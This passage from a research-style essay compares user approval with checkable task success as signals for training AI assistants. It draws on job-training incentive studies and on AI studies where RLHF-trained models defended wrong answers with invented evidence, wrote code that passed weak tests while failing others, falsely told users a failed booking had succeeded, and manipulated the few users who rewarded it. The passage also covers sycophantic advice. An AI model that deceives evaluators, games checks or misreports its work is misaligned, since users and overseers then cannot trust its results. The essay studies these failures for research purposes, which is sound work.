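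These measures are outcome signals because they did not depend on trainees' opinions of the course. The programme was meant to raise earnings above what people would have earned without it, but the measures recorded only what people earned afterwards. A centre could therefore score well by admitting people who would have found jobs anyway, a practice known as cream skimming.

The evidence that centres did this is mixed. Heckman and colleagues cite an analysis of Tennessee data from 1987, which estimated that the share of trainees placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had entered the programme at random. Some of that gap may reflect who chose to apply. A study of four centres found that, among accepted applicants, those without a high school education or recent work were less likely to be enrolled. In Corpus Christi, Texas, however, caseworkers favoured applicants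 whose predicted earnings were low, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest.

Staff could also influence when a case counted. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, explain that an important early measure recorded whether trainees had a job on the day they officially left the programme. Many trainees moved in and out of work from week to week, so the result depended on the day chosen. A centre could keep a trainee's file open during the job search and close it as soon as the trainee found work. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke found that staff reported results strategically to maximise their awards. They concluded that this distorted the programme's records and also harmed its real goal.

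To test whether the measures tracked real benefits, Heckman and colleagues used an experiment at 16 centres that randomly gave accepted applicants access to the programme or barred them from it for 18 months. The difference in later earnings between the two groups shows the training's effect. They divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups, by age, education and other characteristics, and checked whether subgroups that did well on the official measures had also gained more from the training.

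Groups with better short-term outcomes mostly had not gained more from the programme. Among women, groups whose hourly wage on leaving was a dollar higher gained about \$578 less over 18 months. Among men, they gained about \$465 more, but the uncertainty was nearly as large as the estimate. Of the 32 such relationships the researchers tested, 20 were negative, including the only one that was statistically significant at the 5% level. No measure explained more than about 12% of the differences between groups. The most encouraging result was for men's employment after 13 weeks. Groups whose employment rate was ten percentage points higher gained about \$1,870 more over 30 months, though this narrowly missed significance.

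The data show that nobody could have relied on the standards to push centres in the right direction, though they are too uncertain to show that the standards pushed centres in the wrong one. One possible reason is that good training leads some people to go back to school, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

Cream skimming did little harm, because the training helped people with quite different prospects by similar amounts. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) adds that its analysis cannot show whether the standards made staff work harder, which might have helped everyone. Later evidence from the Netherlands does not suggest that such a benefit would be large. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied a move to contracts that paid training providers entirely by results. Providers selected clients and gamed the rules,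 with little effect on outcomes. More of the people who were easier to employ found jobs, but the jobs did not last longer.

An assistant judged by its task completion rate has similar incentives. It could turn down difficult requests or interpret them as easier ones. Its successes would also include tasks that users could have done equally well alone.

### How supporters of outcomes answer the proxy objection

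Supporters of outcome signals can accept these objections and still prefer outcomes to approval. Both are imperfect proxies, and the choice between them depends on how badly each one fails when assistants are optimized for it.

A weaker definition of hacking makes that comparison possible. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the assistant before further training. It defines hacking as occurring only if optimising the proxy makes the system worse than the base policy under the true reward. Some imperfect proxies can pass this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy corrected by its method is not hackable in this sense. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, immediate satisfaction failed the test because training on it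 made customers' purchases worse.

Supporters also say that people can repair a checker. The Department of Labor revised its measures as it learned how centres exploited them. *Curbing Creamskimming*, by Courty, Kim and Marschke, reports that caseworkers enrolled more people from groups that the incentives favoured, although they could still choose selectively within each group. A developer can likewise add a missing test to a program's test suite, but making millions of users less susceptible to flattery is much harder. However, Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which each revision can invite new gaming, and they found that the designers were slow to identify and correct the problems.

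An experiment can also measure a service's long-term impact directly. The JTPA experiment took seven years and by one estimate cost over \$21 million, so officials relied on short-term measures instead. A software company can assign users at random for far less, although it must still wait for the results. Short-term measures did best where the work was uniform. Among six other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed, the one most favourable to these measures covered a programme that trained people for a single occupation, as home health aides. Checking whether a function sorts a list is more like that programme than like JTPA as a whole.

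Another remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom propose is dividing the work. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the other tasks to a second worker with weaker incentives. Similarly, a developer could train a coding model hard to pass tests while applying much less optimization pressure to a separate model that gives personal advice.

The disagreement is therefore largely about facts. It depends on whether developers close loopholes faster than models find them, and on whether unscored qualities get worse as the scored ones improve. It also depends on how heavily developers can optimize for an outcome metric, compared with a thumbs-up, before the measure stops tracking real benefit.

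### What users want besides a result

The job-training law told centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" training. Heckman and colleagues point out that benefit and need may conflict. An official who cares about placements would see the caseworkers in Corpus Christi as poor performers, while someone who cares about need might see them as protecting a value the metric left out.

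Any outcome metric for an assistant involves a similar choice. If a woman with advanced cancer asks whether to have another round of chemotherapy, her survival after a year is easy to record, but she may prefer a shorter time at home. A student who asks for help with an essay may want a finished essay, a better mark or the ability to write the next one alone, and an assistant that writes the essay may keep the student from learning to do it. Skalse and colleagues cite *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021), which criticises the assumption that rewards can encode human values.

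People's goals also change during a task. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made this point influential in human-computer interaction. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she watched people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system treated everything they did as a step in a fixed plan, so it often failed to detect when they had misunderstood or were trying something else. Suchman argued that people use plans as rough guides and work out what to do as the situation develops. Someone who asks an assistant for a resignation letter may realise while discussing it that she wants shorter hours instead, and a checker that tests for a finished letter would record a failure.

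Other researchers argue that a product's value goes beyond the task it completes. Marc Hassenzahl distinguishes "do-goals", such as making a phone call, from "be-goals", such as feeling competent or close to other people. A man whose dog has just died may want only comfort from a conversation, and no later measurement would show whether he received it. A user's own rating measures comfort or clarity, though imperfectly, and a test suite does not.

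Autonomy is the value most at risk. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum treat it as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them achieve their goals. They argue that software that acts for people must allow for changes in those goals. In *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2020), Calvo, Peters, Vold and Ryan add that a system can support autonomy at one level while reducing it at another, as when an app offers many choices on screen but takes up more of someone's day than they would like.

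An assistant rewarded for results has a reason to limit this freedom. Even the hindsight value does not penalise a lie that leads to a good purchase. A health assistant rewarded for its users' weight loss could frighten them with exaggerated risks. If they lost weight, this would count as a success, even though the assistant had deceived them for their own good.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against treating adults this way. He held that a person's own good is not sufficient reason to force him to act against his will. Mill thought that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Most advice about careers, money or health concerns risks rather than certainties,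 so on Mill's view an assistant should inform its users and leave the decision to them.

### How supporters of outcomes answer the autonomy objection

Their first reply is that approval does not protect autonomy either. A customer who wrongly believes a television has 8K resolution is not making a free choice in any useful sense. Friedman and Nissenbaum themselves list misrepresentation by software as a threat to autonomy.

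Supporters can also let users choose the outcome, as with Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward or Anderson and colleagues' opt-in mode. This is close to the standard Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in *Nudge* (2008), that influence should make people better off "as judged by themselves" and leave their options open.

That standard helps less when people change their minds. Someone who asks for strict help with quitting smoking in January may want to be left alone in March. An assistant that sticks to the January goal overrides the person it is talking to, but one that follows the March goal may be giving in to the craving it was supposed to help with. Asking about regret a year later does not fully resolve this, because the assistant has had a year to influence the answer.

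Deception for a good cause is easier to deal with. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that employers use rules where they cannot measure performance well, for example by banning outside work instead of rewarding loyalty. A developer could similarly forbid false statements and pressure, whatever their results, and keep a separate rating for comfort and clarity. This means giving up the idea that one outcome score is enough, but many supporters of outcome measures never held that idea.

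The remaining disagreement is partly moral, but some of it can be tested. Researchers could ask users at the end of a conversation what they had wanted, and count how often the checker had judged success against a different goal. They could also test whether assistants trained on outcomes are more likely than others to exaggerate, frighten users or withhold options when doing so would improve the result. The study with real shoppers cannot settle this, because its short task with one fixed requirement gave people little opportunity to change their minds.

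## Do user approval and task success come apart?

If satisfied users were nearly always users whose task had succeeded, developers would hardly need outcome signals. They could rely on ratings, which are cheap and cover every topic. Researchers who built telephone systems in the 1990s expected something close to this. In *PARADISE* (1997), Marilyn Walker, Diane Litman, Candace Kamm and Alicia Abella proposed predicting a caller's satisfaction from two things, whether the task succeeded and what the conversation cost the caller:

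$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,N(c_i)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how well the details the system recorded, such as a departure city and time, match the right ones, after correcting for chance matches. The $c_i$ measure drawbacks of the call, such as its length or the number of times the caller had to repeat something. $N$ puts all the measures on a common scale. To find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$, the developer surveys some callers and fits the formula to their reported satisfaction. The fitted formula can then estimate satisfaction from call records alone.

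This model is reasonable when callers can recognise a failure. Someone who asks for trains to Boston and hears the times for Austin will notice. But when Walker and colleagues later fitted such formulas to working telephone systems, the success measure that helped predict satisfaction was often the caller's own report that the task was complete. A caller who wrongly believes the system has booked a ticket will also report success.

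### Training makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval widens the gap between how often a model seems right and how often it is right. In the first of two tasks, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. In the second task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

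Thirty-five human evaluators recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF.

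The key measure is the false approval rate, the share of failed responses that people approve. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in difficulty could not explain the result. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

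| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The trained model reportedly defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed others.

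The programming result has a cause besides approval. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests. It matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The model was therefore learning to pass a weak check that missed the same faults a hurried person missed.

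The models had seven billion parameters and were trained in 2024 on a single kind of reward, so the exact figures are weak evidence about assistants in 2026. The time limits also made errors easier to miss. But few users spend more than three minutes checking an assistant's answer, and training a model of any size on approval can reward errors that evaluators miss.

### From simulated thumbs to real ones

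Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators to be accurate, but ordinary users rate responses by how much they like them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on ratings from simulated users who rated this way. The models learned to earn good ratings by deceiving or manipulating users. In one setting, an assistant that had failed to make a booking told the user it had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, the model encouraged harmful habits in users who welcomed encouragement.

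Williams and colleagues also varied the share of simulated users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% did, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating everyone else normally. A developer inspecting a random sample of conversations would probably have seen little wrong. Adding ordinary safety training, or using another model to remove bad examples, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

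The simulated users had fixed characters and gave feedback as the experimenters had specified, so the study could not show how often real people reward deception. Two later developments involve real users. One is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, in which the reward based on thumbs data was only one of several changes. The other is a study of feedback on Anthropic's assistant, Claude.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They measured three forms of "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to leave a person less able to run their own life. A conversation could lead users to false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement with the assistant's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions and actions, such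 as what to write to a former partner.

For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. This held across subjects. Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common type, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers could rarely observe what users did next, so the finding concerns risk.

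Some conversations, however, contained signs that harm had already happened, and approval depended on the kind of harm. Approval was above average where users had adopted a false belief. Most of these users expressed continued belief, and some had ended relationships or spent money because of it. Some had come to believe that the authorities were watching them, and thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral verdicts. These users often expressed regret. Some, for example, had sent a message Claude had written and then felt "it wasn't me".

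Part of this split comes from how the classifier works. It identifies false beliefs partly through statements of agreement and harmful actions partly through statements of regret, so some users in the first group will inevitably be happy and some in the second unhappy. Still, the split is consistent with the argument for hindsight ratings, though it also shows their limit. A later rating would reflect the harm from the unwelcome message to a former partner, but not the harm from the imagined surveillance while the user still believed in it.

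The data from Sharma and colleagues show that approval does not reliably fall when a conversation carries these risks, but they do not show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A person who wants help with a breakup may also be more inclined to thank an assistant than a person debugging a spreadsheet, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject.

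### Satisfaction and success in customer service

Disempowerment is hard to verify, so a stricter comparison needs tasks with a definite result. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) provides such a comparison from Amazon. It examines whether a common way of choosing between versions of a customer service assistant picks the version that completes more tasks. In this method, a language model plays the customer, a second model judges the conversations, and the developer releases the version with the higher score.

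The conversations came mainly from τ²-bench, a set of simulated tasks for an online shop and an airline. The assistant reads and changes a database of orders or reservations, and a checker compares the final database with the required one. The airline checker uses only a fixed program. Some shop tasks also use a language model to check what the assistant told the customer, but this changed only 4.5% of results. Bodhwani and colleagues tested 14 models from six providers, most at two randomness settings, which gave 25 assistants and about 3,700 conversations.

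Three people also rated 150 conversations from a separate set of 12 versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a scale of 1 to 7 and did not know which conversations had succeeded. Four versions were deliberately handicapped, for example by a cap on the length of each reply. The raters agreed well, so their scores were not just noise.

The raters' satisfaction had a correlation of −0.147 with success, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. With 150 conversations, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0, which leaves little room for a useful positive link in this sample. The raters were satisfied with 40 conversations, scoring them 5 or more, and 23 of those (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate across all 150 was almost the same, at 57.3%, so a developer could not use the raters' satisfaction to judge whether a task had succeeded.

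The panel's other ratings were no better as measures of task success. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return had correlations with success between −0.17 and 0.09. These ratings were correlated with one another, so they roughly measure a single impression of whether the conversation felt good.

One simulated customer asked how many kinds of T-shirt the shop had and wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to purple, small, V-neck polyester ones. The assistant confirmed his identity, listed the options and said it had made the changes. He left satisfied, and the panel's average score was 5.5. But the assistant had not changed one of the pending orders. It got 12 of 13 actions right, and the checker, which gives no partial credit, recorded a failure.

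The crippled version that ran out of steps mid-task never succeeded, yet its average rating of 4.64 was higher than that of most working versions. Each reply seemed helpful until the conversation stopped. A successful conversation can also disappoint the user, because some tasks in this benchmark require the assistant to refuse a request that company policy forbids. This may help explain why the correlation was slightly negative.

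The panel's design makes a weak relation more likely. Raters were instructed to judge "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an assistant could feel great without solving the problem. They read somebody else's conversation, had nothing at stake and could not see the database. A real customer would eventually notice a blue T-shirt, but usually only after rating the chat.

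SimulatorArena includes conversations between AI mathematics tutors and real people rather than simulated customers. In a smaller sample of these, 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended with a wrong answer. In one, the student had to find the total number of passes when 11 players each passed a ball three times to every other player. The tutor correctly found 30 passes per player but gave a total of 165 instead of 330, and the student rated the conversation 10 out of 10.

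### What a better-informed judge adds

Bodhwani and colleagues used language models as two kinds of judge. One was told to act as a shopper and rate how the conversation felt, based only on the messages. The other was told to act as a supervisor and was shown the customer's goal and every action the assistant took in the database. Its instructions put following company policy first and solving the problem second.

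The table shows how often approved conversations had failed. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Rater | Failure rate among approved conversations | Failure rate among all conversations | Success outscored failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Model as shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
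| Model as supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The supervisor's approval was associated with half the risk of failure. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than the judge's ability. Their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of evidence from the effect of instructions, because the supervisor both saw more and was told to look for success. The supervisor also made serious mistakes. It gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although it could see the record of the assistant's actions. In a smaller comparison, 30 of the 63 conversations it approved (47.6%) had failed.

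The supervisor was much better at ranking assistants. Its average scores put the 25 assistants in almost the same order as their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. When two assistants' success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, it scored the worse one higher in under 1% of pairs. When they were closer than that, it scored the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs, or 31%. The plausible range for that last figure is wide, from 12% to 50%, but developers often have to choose between versions this similar. Averaging four judges gave the same error rate, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

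Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend a routine of periodic calibration:

1. The developer runs a range of assistants on tasks with a reliable checker and compares the judge's ranking with the true success rates. This shows how large a difference must be before the judge can be trusted.
2. For everyday changes, the developer uses the cheap judge, at about \$0.60 per decision, but only for differences of that size. A free check of whether each conversation reached its end catches versions that break off early.
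3. When two candidates are too close, the developer goes back to the checker. The same applies after a change of judge, simulated customer or type of assistant.

The free check has limited use because 96.5% of the 1,485 failures among the 25 assistants came in conversations that ended normally. Bodhwani and colleagues also could not fix the judge by adjusting its scores. An adjustment based on human ratings raised the judge's correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the customers used to make the adjustment, but the correlation fell to 0.68 on a type of customer left out.

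Letting the judge abstain on close pairs lowered its error rate to 14.8%, but it then gave a verdict on fewer than half of them. A judge from Anthropic favoured Anthropic's models by about 0.75 points on the seven-point scale, relative to a judge from OpenAI. This didn't change the ranking, but it might change the results against a fixed pass mark.

The routine requires tasks that resemble the real work and have a checker. Bodhwani and colleagues did not test it on live customers. A developer whose users mostly want marriage advice would have no such tasks to calibrate against, and a judge that does well on airline bookings may do badly on marriage advice.

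### When users can see the result

Satisfaction can track success when users can tell how well the task went. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, asked 776 people to talk to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes and then rate it. Overall satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with how effective people thought the assistant had been at the task, more strongly than with any other quality they rated. Its correlation with how natural the assistant sounded was 0.63.

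This is good evidence that people care about getting things done. But the same person gave both ratings at the same time, and a user who wrongly believed that the assistant had booked a flight could give high marks on both. A correlation between the ratings therefore cannot show that either one tracks the actual outcome.

The study also made success unusually easy to see. In 40% of the conversations, participants gave the assistant a practical task, such as shopping or managing a calendar. An on-screen panel showed whether it had taken the required steps, and participants earned an extra dollar for success on goal-oriented tasks. Unlike the customer with the T-shirts, they could see the result, and they had a financial reason to care about it.

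The users' complaints fit the idea that people react to the faults they can perceive. Of 621 people who reported a problem, 43% mentioned robotic or unnatural speech and 24% said the assistant failed to carry out the task. Only 5% mentioned incorrect or unreliable information, and 2% said the assistant was too agreeable. These last two faults may have been rare, or people may seldom have noticed them.

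Gan and colleagues also compared satisfaction with scores on 40 standard tests of speech and language, which did not depend on the participants' opinions. Across the seven assistants, the correlation was 0.85. With so few assistants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Even a correlation of 0.3 would conflict with the strongest reading of GAUGE, that satisfaction carries no information about quality.

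### When the checker and the user disagree

So far, disagreements between user approval and task success have been evidence against approval as a measure. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found cases in *PersonaCUABench* where the checker was wrong instead. They gave nine web-browsing models 74 tasks, such as finding information or hiring a freelancer on a copy of a real site. A language model played 44 users, including retired people and busy managers, who each put the original task in their own words. The same model then rated the result from the user's point of view.

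Simulated users often mistook failures for successes. Of 800 failed tasks that involved taking an action on a site, they thought 56% were complete when the assistant finished. After seeing what had changed on the site, they thought 27% were complete. Some assistants had misreported the result. Among failures in which the user had not asked the assistant to stop early, users gave those with an inaccurate final report an average rating of 3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the rest.

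The checker also recorded failures when the assistant had done what the user wanted. One simulated retiree wanted to agree a fixed price with a freelancer before the assistant sent an offer. The assistant prepared the offer and stopped, and the user gave it 5 out of 5. The checker recorded a failure because no offer had been sent. Of 343 action-task runs that scored lower with the rewritten request than with the original, 138 included a stop that the user had asked for. In these cases the user's rating was a better measure of good service than the checker's result.

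Simulated users were also sometimes unhappy with successful work. When assistants met every official requirement of a rewritten request, 63% of users gave the top rating and 26% gave 3 or less. With the original wording, 84% gave the top rating. Some users may have added a wish that the checker did not cover, or disliked how the assistant presented a correct answer.

All these users were simulated, and language models tend to be more polite and forthcoming as customers than people are, so the percentages may differ for real users. The examples still show why a developer should not treat every disagreement as flattery. Some disagreements come from a user's false belief, and others from a checker that tests for the wrong thing. To tell them apart, a developer needs a record of what the user asked for and what happened.

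### Why averages can agree when single conversations do not

User satisfaction and task success can have a correlation of 0.85 across seven assistants but near zero across 150 conversations, because the first correlation compares averages for each assistant and the second compares individual conversations. Better assistants can have more satisfied users on average even if a satisfied user is hardly more likely than a dissatisfied one to have had a successful conversation.

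Suppose assistant A completes 80 of 100 tasks and assistant B completes 40 of 100. A is also quicker and writes more clearly, so 70% of its users are satisfied, compared with 50% for B. With either assistant, users are equally likely to be satisfied whether their tasks succeeded or failed.

| | Successes | Satisfied with a success | Failures | Satisfied with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
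| Assistant B | 40 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 120 | 76 (63%) | 80 | 44 (55%) |

Satisfaction ranks the two assistants correctly. But within each assistant its correlation with success is exactly zero, and across all 200 conversations it is only 0.08. In general, if $S$ is satisfaction, $Y$ is success and $m$ is the assistant, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y)=\operatorname{Cov}\big(\bar S_m,\bar Y_m\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y\mid m)\big]$$

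Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The first term on the right measures how the assistants' averages, $\bar S_m$ and $\bar Y_m$, vary together. The second measures how the two quantities vary together across conversations with the same assistant. A study that compares only averages measures the first term but not the second.

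Averaging also removes much of the noise in individual ratings. Some customers are impatient and others generous, but these differences largely cancel out over a hundred conversations, so even small differences between assistants become visible.

Both patterns appear in GAUGE. Ratings from the model that played a shopper distinguished successful conversations from failed ones no better than chance. But its average ratings for the 25 assistants, published by Bodhwani and colleagues, correlate at about 0.77 with the assistants' success rates. The weakest models were both unpleasant to deal with and bad at the tasks. Similarly, the human panel's average ratings for the 12 versions of Claude correlate at about 0.5 with their success rates, although the correlation across single conversations was slightly negative.

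Whether average satisfaction and average success agree across assistants depends on why the assistants differ. If a more capable model both solves more problems and writes better replies, satisfaction and success will rise together. But if two versions differ mainly because one has had more training on ratings, satisfaction can rise while success stays the same or falls. This happened with the models Wen and colleagues trained and, more severely, with the shopping chatbots in the *RLHS* experiments.

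A strong correlation between approval and success across many products is a weak reason to train on approval, because training usually rewards single responses, where the correlation can be close to zero. Training on approval can also break the correlation between averages. To find out whether approval still tracks success, a developer has to measure both again on the new version.

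## How much assistant work can be checked, and how good are the checks?

To measure success on each new version, a developer needs tasks whose results someone can check. Many requests have no such result by the end of the conversation. Even when a check exists, it may test for something other than the work the user wanted. These limits are separate, so a test that covers half of all requests is still of little use if it passes bad work as readily as good.

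### What people ask for

The largest public record of consumer use is OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT accounts that individuals usually manage themselves. A language model sorts a million messages a month by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that the largest topic in September 2026 was practical guidance, at 28.1%, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Writing made up 21.4%, and images and other media 8.8%. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% in July 2024 to 4.6%. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) puts information seeking, which covers facts, products and recipes, at 20.2%.

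People use Claude somewhat differently. Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by their main output, both in ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. An earlier Anthropic study classified conversations by task and found that coding made up 35% in February 2026, according to The Decoder (2026). The share of coding therefore depends a good deal on the product and on how researchers classify conversations.

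Emotional support accounts for a small share of messages in the available figures, though these are old. According to the United Nations University's summary of OpenAI's 2025 data, 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role-play.

The table combines these figures with a rough judgement about typical requests of each kind.

| Kind of work | Share of ChatGPT messages, September 2026 | Share of Claude conversations, 2026 | Can anyone check the result? |
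|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, mathematics, data analysis | 4.6% | About a sixth (code and technical work) | Now, with tests or a known answer |
| Factual questions | 20.2%, including products and recipes | 17% (explanations) | Now for settled facts; later for a purchase or a meal |
| Writing | 21.4% | About a third (all written deliverables) | Hardly, apart from details such as length or quoted figures |
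| Advice and tutoring | 28.1% | 11% (guidance) | Later, if at all, for example through an exam or a paid-off debt |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | No comparable figure | Hardly |
| Emotional support | About 2% in 2025 | No comparable figure | Hardly |

Only the work in the first row can mostly be checked immediately. Counting every factual question as checkable too raises the checkable share from about 5% to about 25% for ChatGPT, and from about a sixth to about a third for Claude. The higher figures overstate the share, because many information requests are about which product to buy. But some tutoring involves sums with a known answer, so a little of the advice row is checkable too.

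Independent data also suggest that coverage is low. Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (2026) reports that SparkToro, a market research firm, analyzed 41,961 conversations from Americans who had agreed to share their histories. Requests for images and visual design were the largest category at 17.6%, followed by information and entertainment (14.4%) and writing and communication (12.7%). SparkToro counted conversations rather than messages, and its panel members volunteered, so its percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

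All these figures leave out much of the work that is easiest to check. OpenAI's figures omit business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, and Anthropic's output shares omit Claude Code. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the ChatGPT labels come from an automated classifier and that OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people are more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task, and a finished product at least gives a checker something to inspect.

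The checkable share of assistant work would be larger if it were measured by computing used rather than by number of conversations. Anthropic found that, among work conversations, building an app takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation takes about a fifth as many as the median.

Even when a request is of a kind that can be checked, there is often no ready way to check the answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula seldom supplies test cases, and OpenAI has no answer key for a question a user has just made up. Developers therefore run most checks on prepared problems and infer from the results how well the assistant will do in real conversations.

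### Steering by the checkable part

Suppose that a developer can check a share $c$ of requests. A new version changes average quality by $\Delta_{\text{checked}}$ on those requests and by $\Delta_{\text{unchecked}}$ on the rest. If every request counts equally, the overall change is

$$\Delta=c\,\Delta_{\text{checked}}+(1-c)\,\Delta_{\text{unchecked}}$$

A developer who looks only at checked work will release any version that improves it. If the checked share of work is $c=0.25$, a 2-point loss on the rest cancels a 6-point gain on checked work. If $c=0.05$, a loss of about 0.3 points cancels the same gain, and no one would notice a loss that small without looking for it.

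The formula does not imply that unchecked work gets worse. If a more capable model is better at everything, guiding development by the checkable work does no harm. The danger is a change that improves the checked work or leaves it unchanged while making the rest worse, as sycophancy did in the GPT-4o update.

The available evidence suggests that much sycophancy occurs on subjects without an answer key. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, roughly 6% of its sample. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. For instance, Claude might agree that a user's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only the user's side.

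Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which people pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. People pushed back most often about relationships. The researchers did not run the sycophancy classifier on coding conversations, so the study does not show how much more sycophantic Claude is when it gives advice than when it does work that can be checked.

Rare conversations can also have high stakes. The sample included questions about medication doses, infant care and immigration, and some people said they used Claude because they could not afford a professional. Counting every request equally gives a question about a child's medicine the same weight as a request for a birthday rhyme.

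### False passes and false failures

A check can accept work that does not do what the user wanted (a false pass) or reject work that does (a false failure). In the invented example below, two assistants each write 100 programs. The tests wrongly reject 10% of each assistant's good programs. They wrongly accept 25% of assistant A's faulty programs but 60% of assistant B's, because most of B's mistakes are in places the tests do not cover.

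| | Good, passes | Good, fails (false failure) | Faulty, passes (false pass) | Faulty, fails | Reported success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 54 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 64% | 60% |
| Assistant B | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 75% | 50% |

Assistant A's reported score is close to its true score, but only because the tests' errors partly cancel out. The tests give the wrong result for 16 of its 100 programs, which matters little for a published score but a good deal for training, where each result becomes a reward. Assistant B's reported score is 11 points higher than A's, although its true score is 10 points lower.

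In general, if $p$ is the true success rate, $f$ the share of good work that the checker rejects, and $g$ the share of faulty work that it accepts, the reported rate is

$$q=p(1-f)+(1-p)g$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same for two assistants, the reported gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-f-g$. With error rates of 10% and 25%, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 6.5, so even a rather poor checker can rank assistants correctly. The ranking can reverse only when the error rates differ between the assistants, as they do in the table. Training can create such a difference by rewarding faults that the tests miss, even if neither the developers nor the model intended it.

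### Code that passes but that maintainers would not accept

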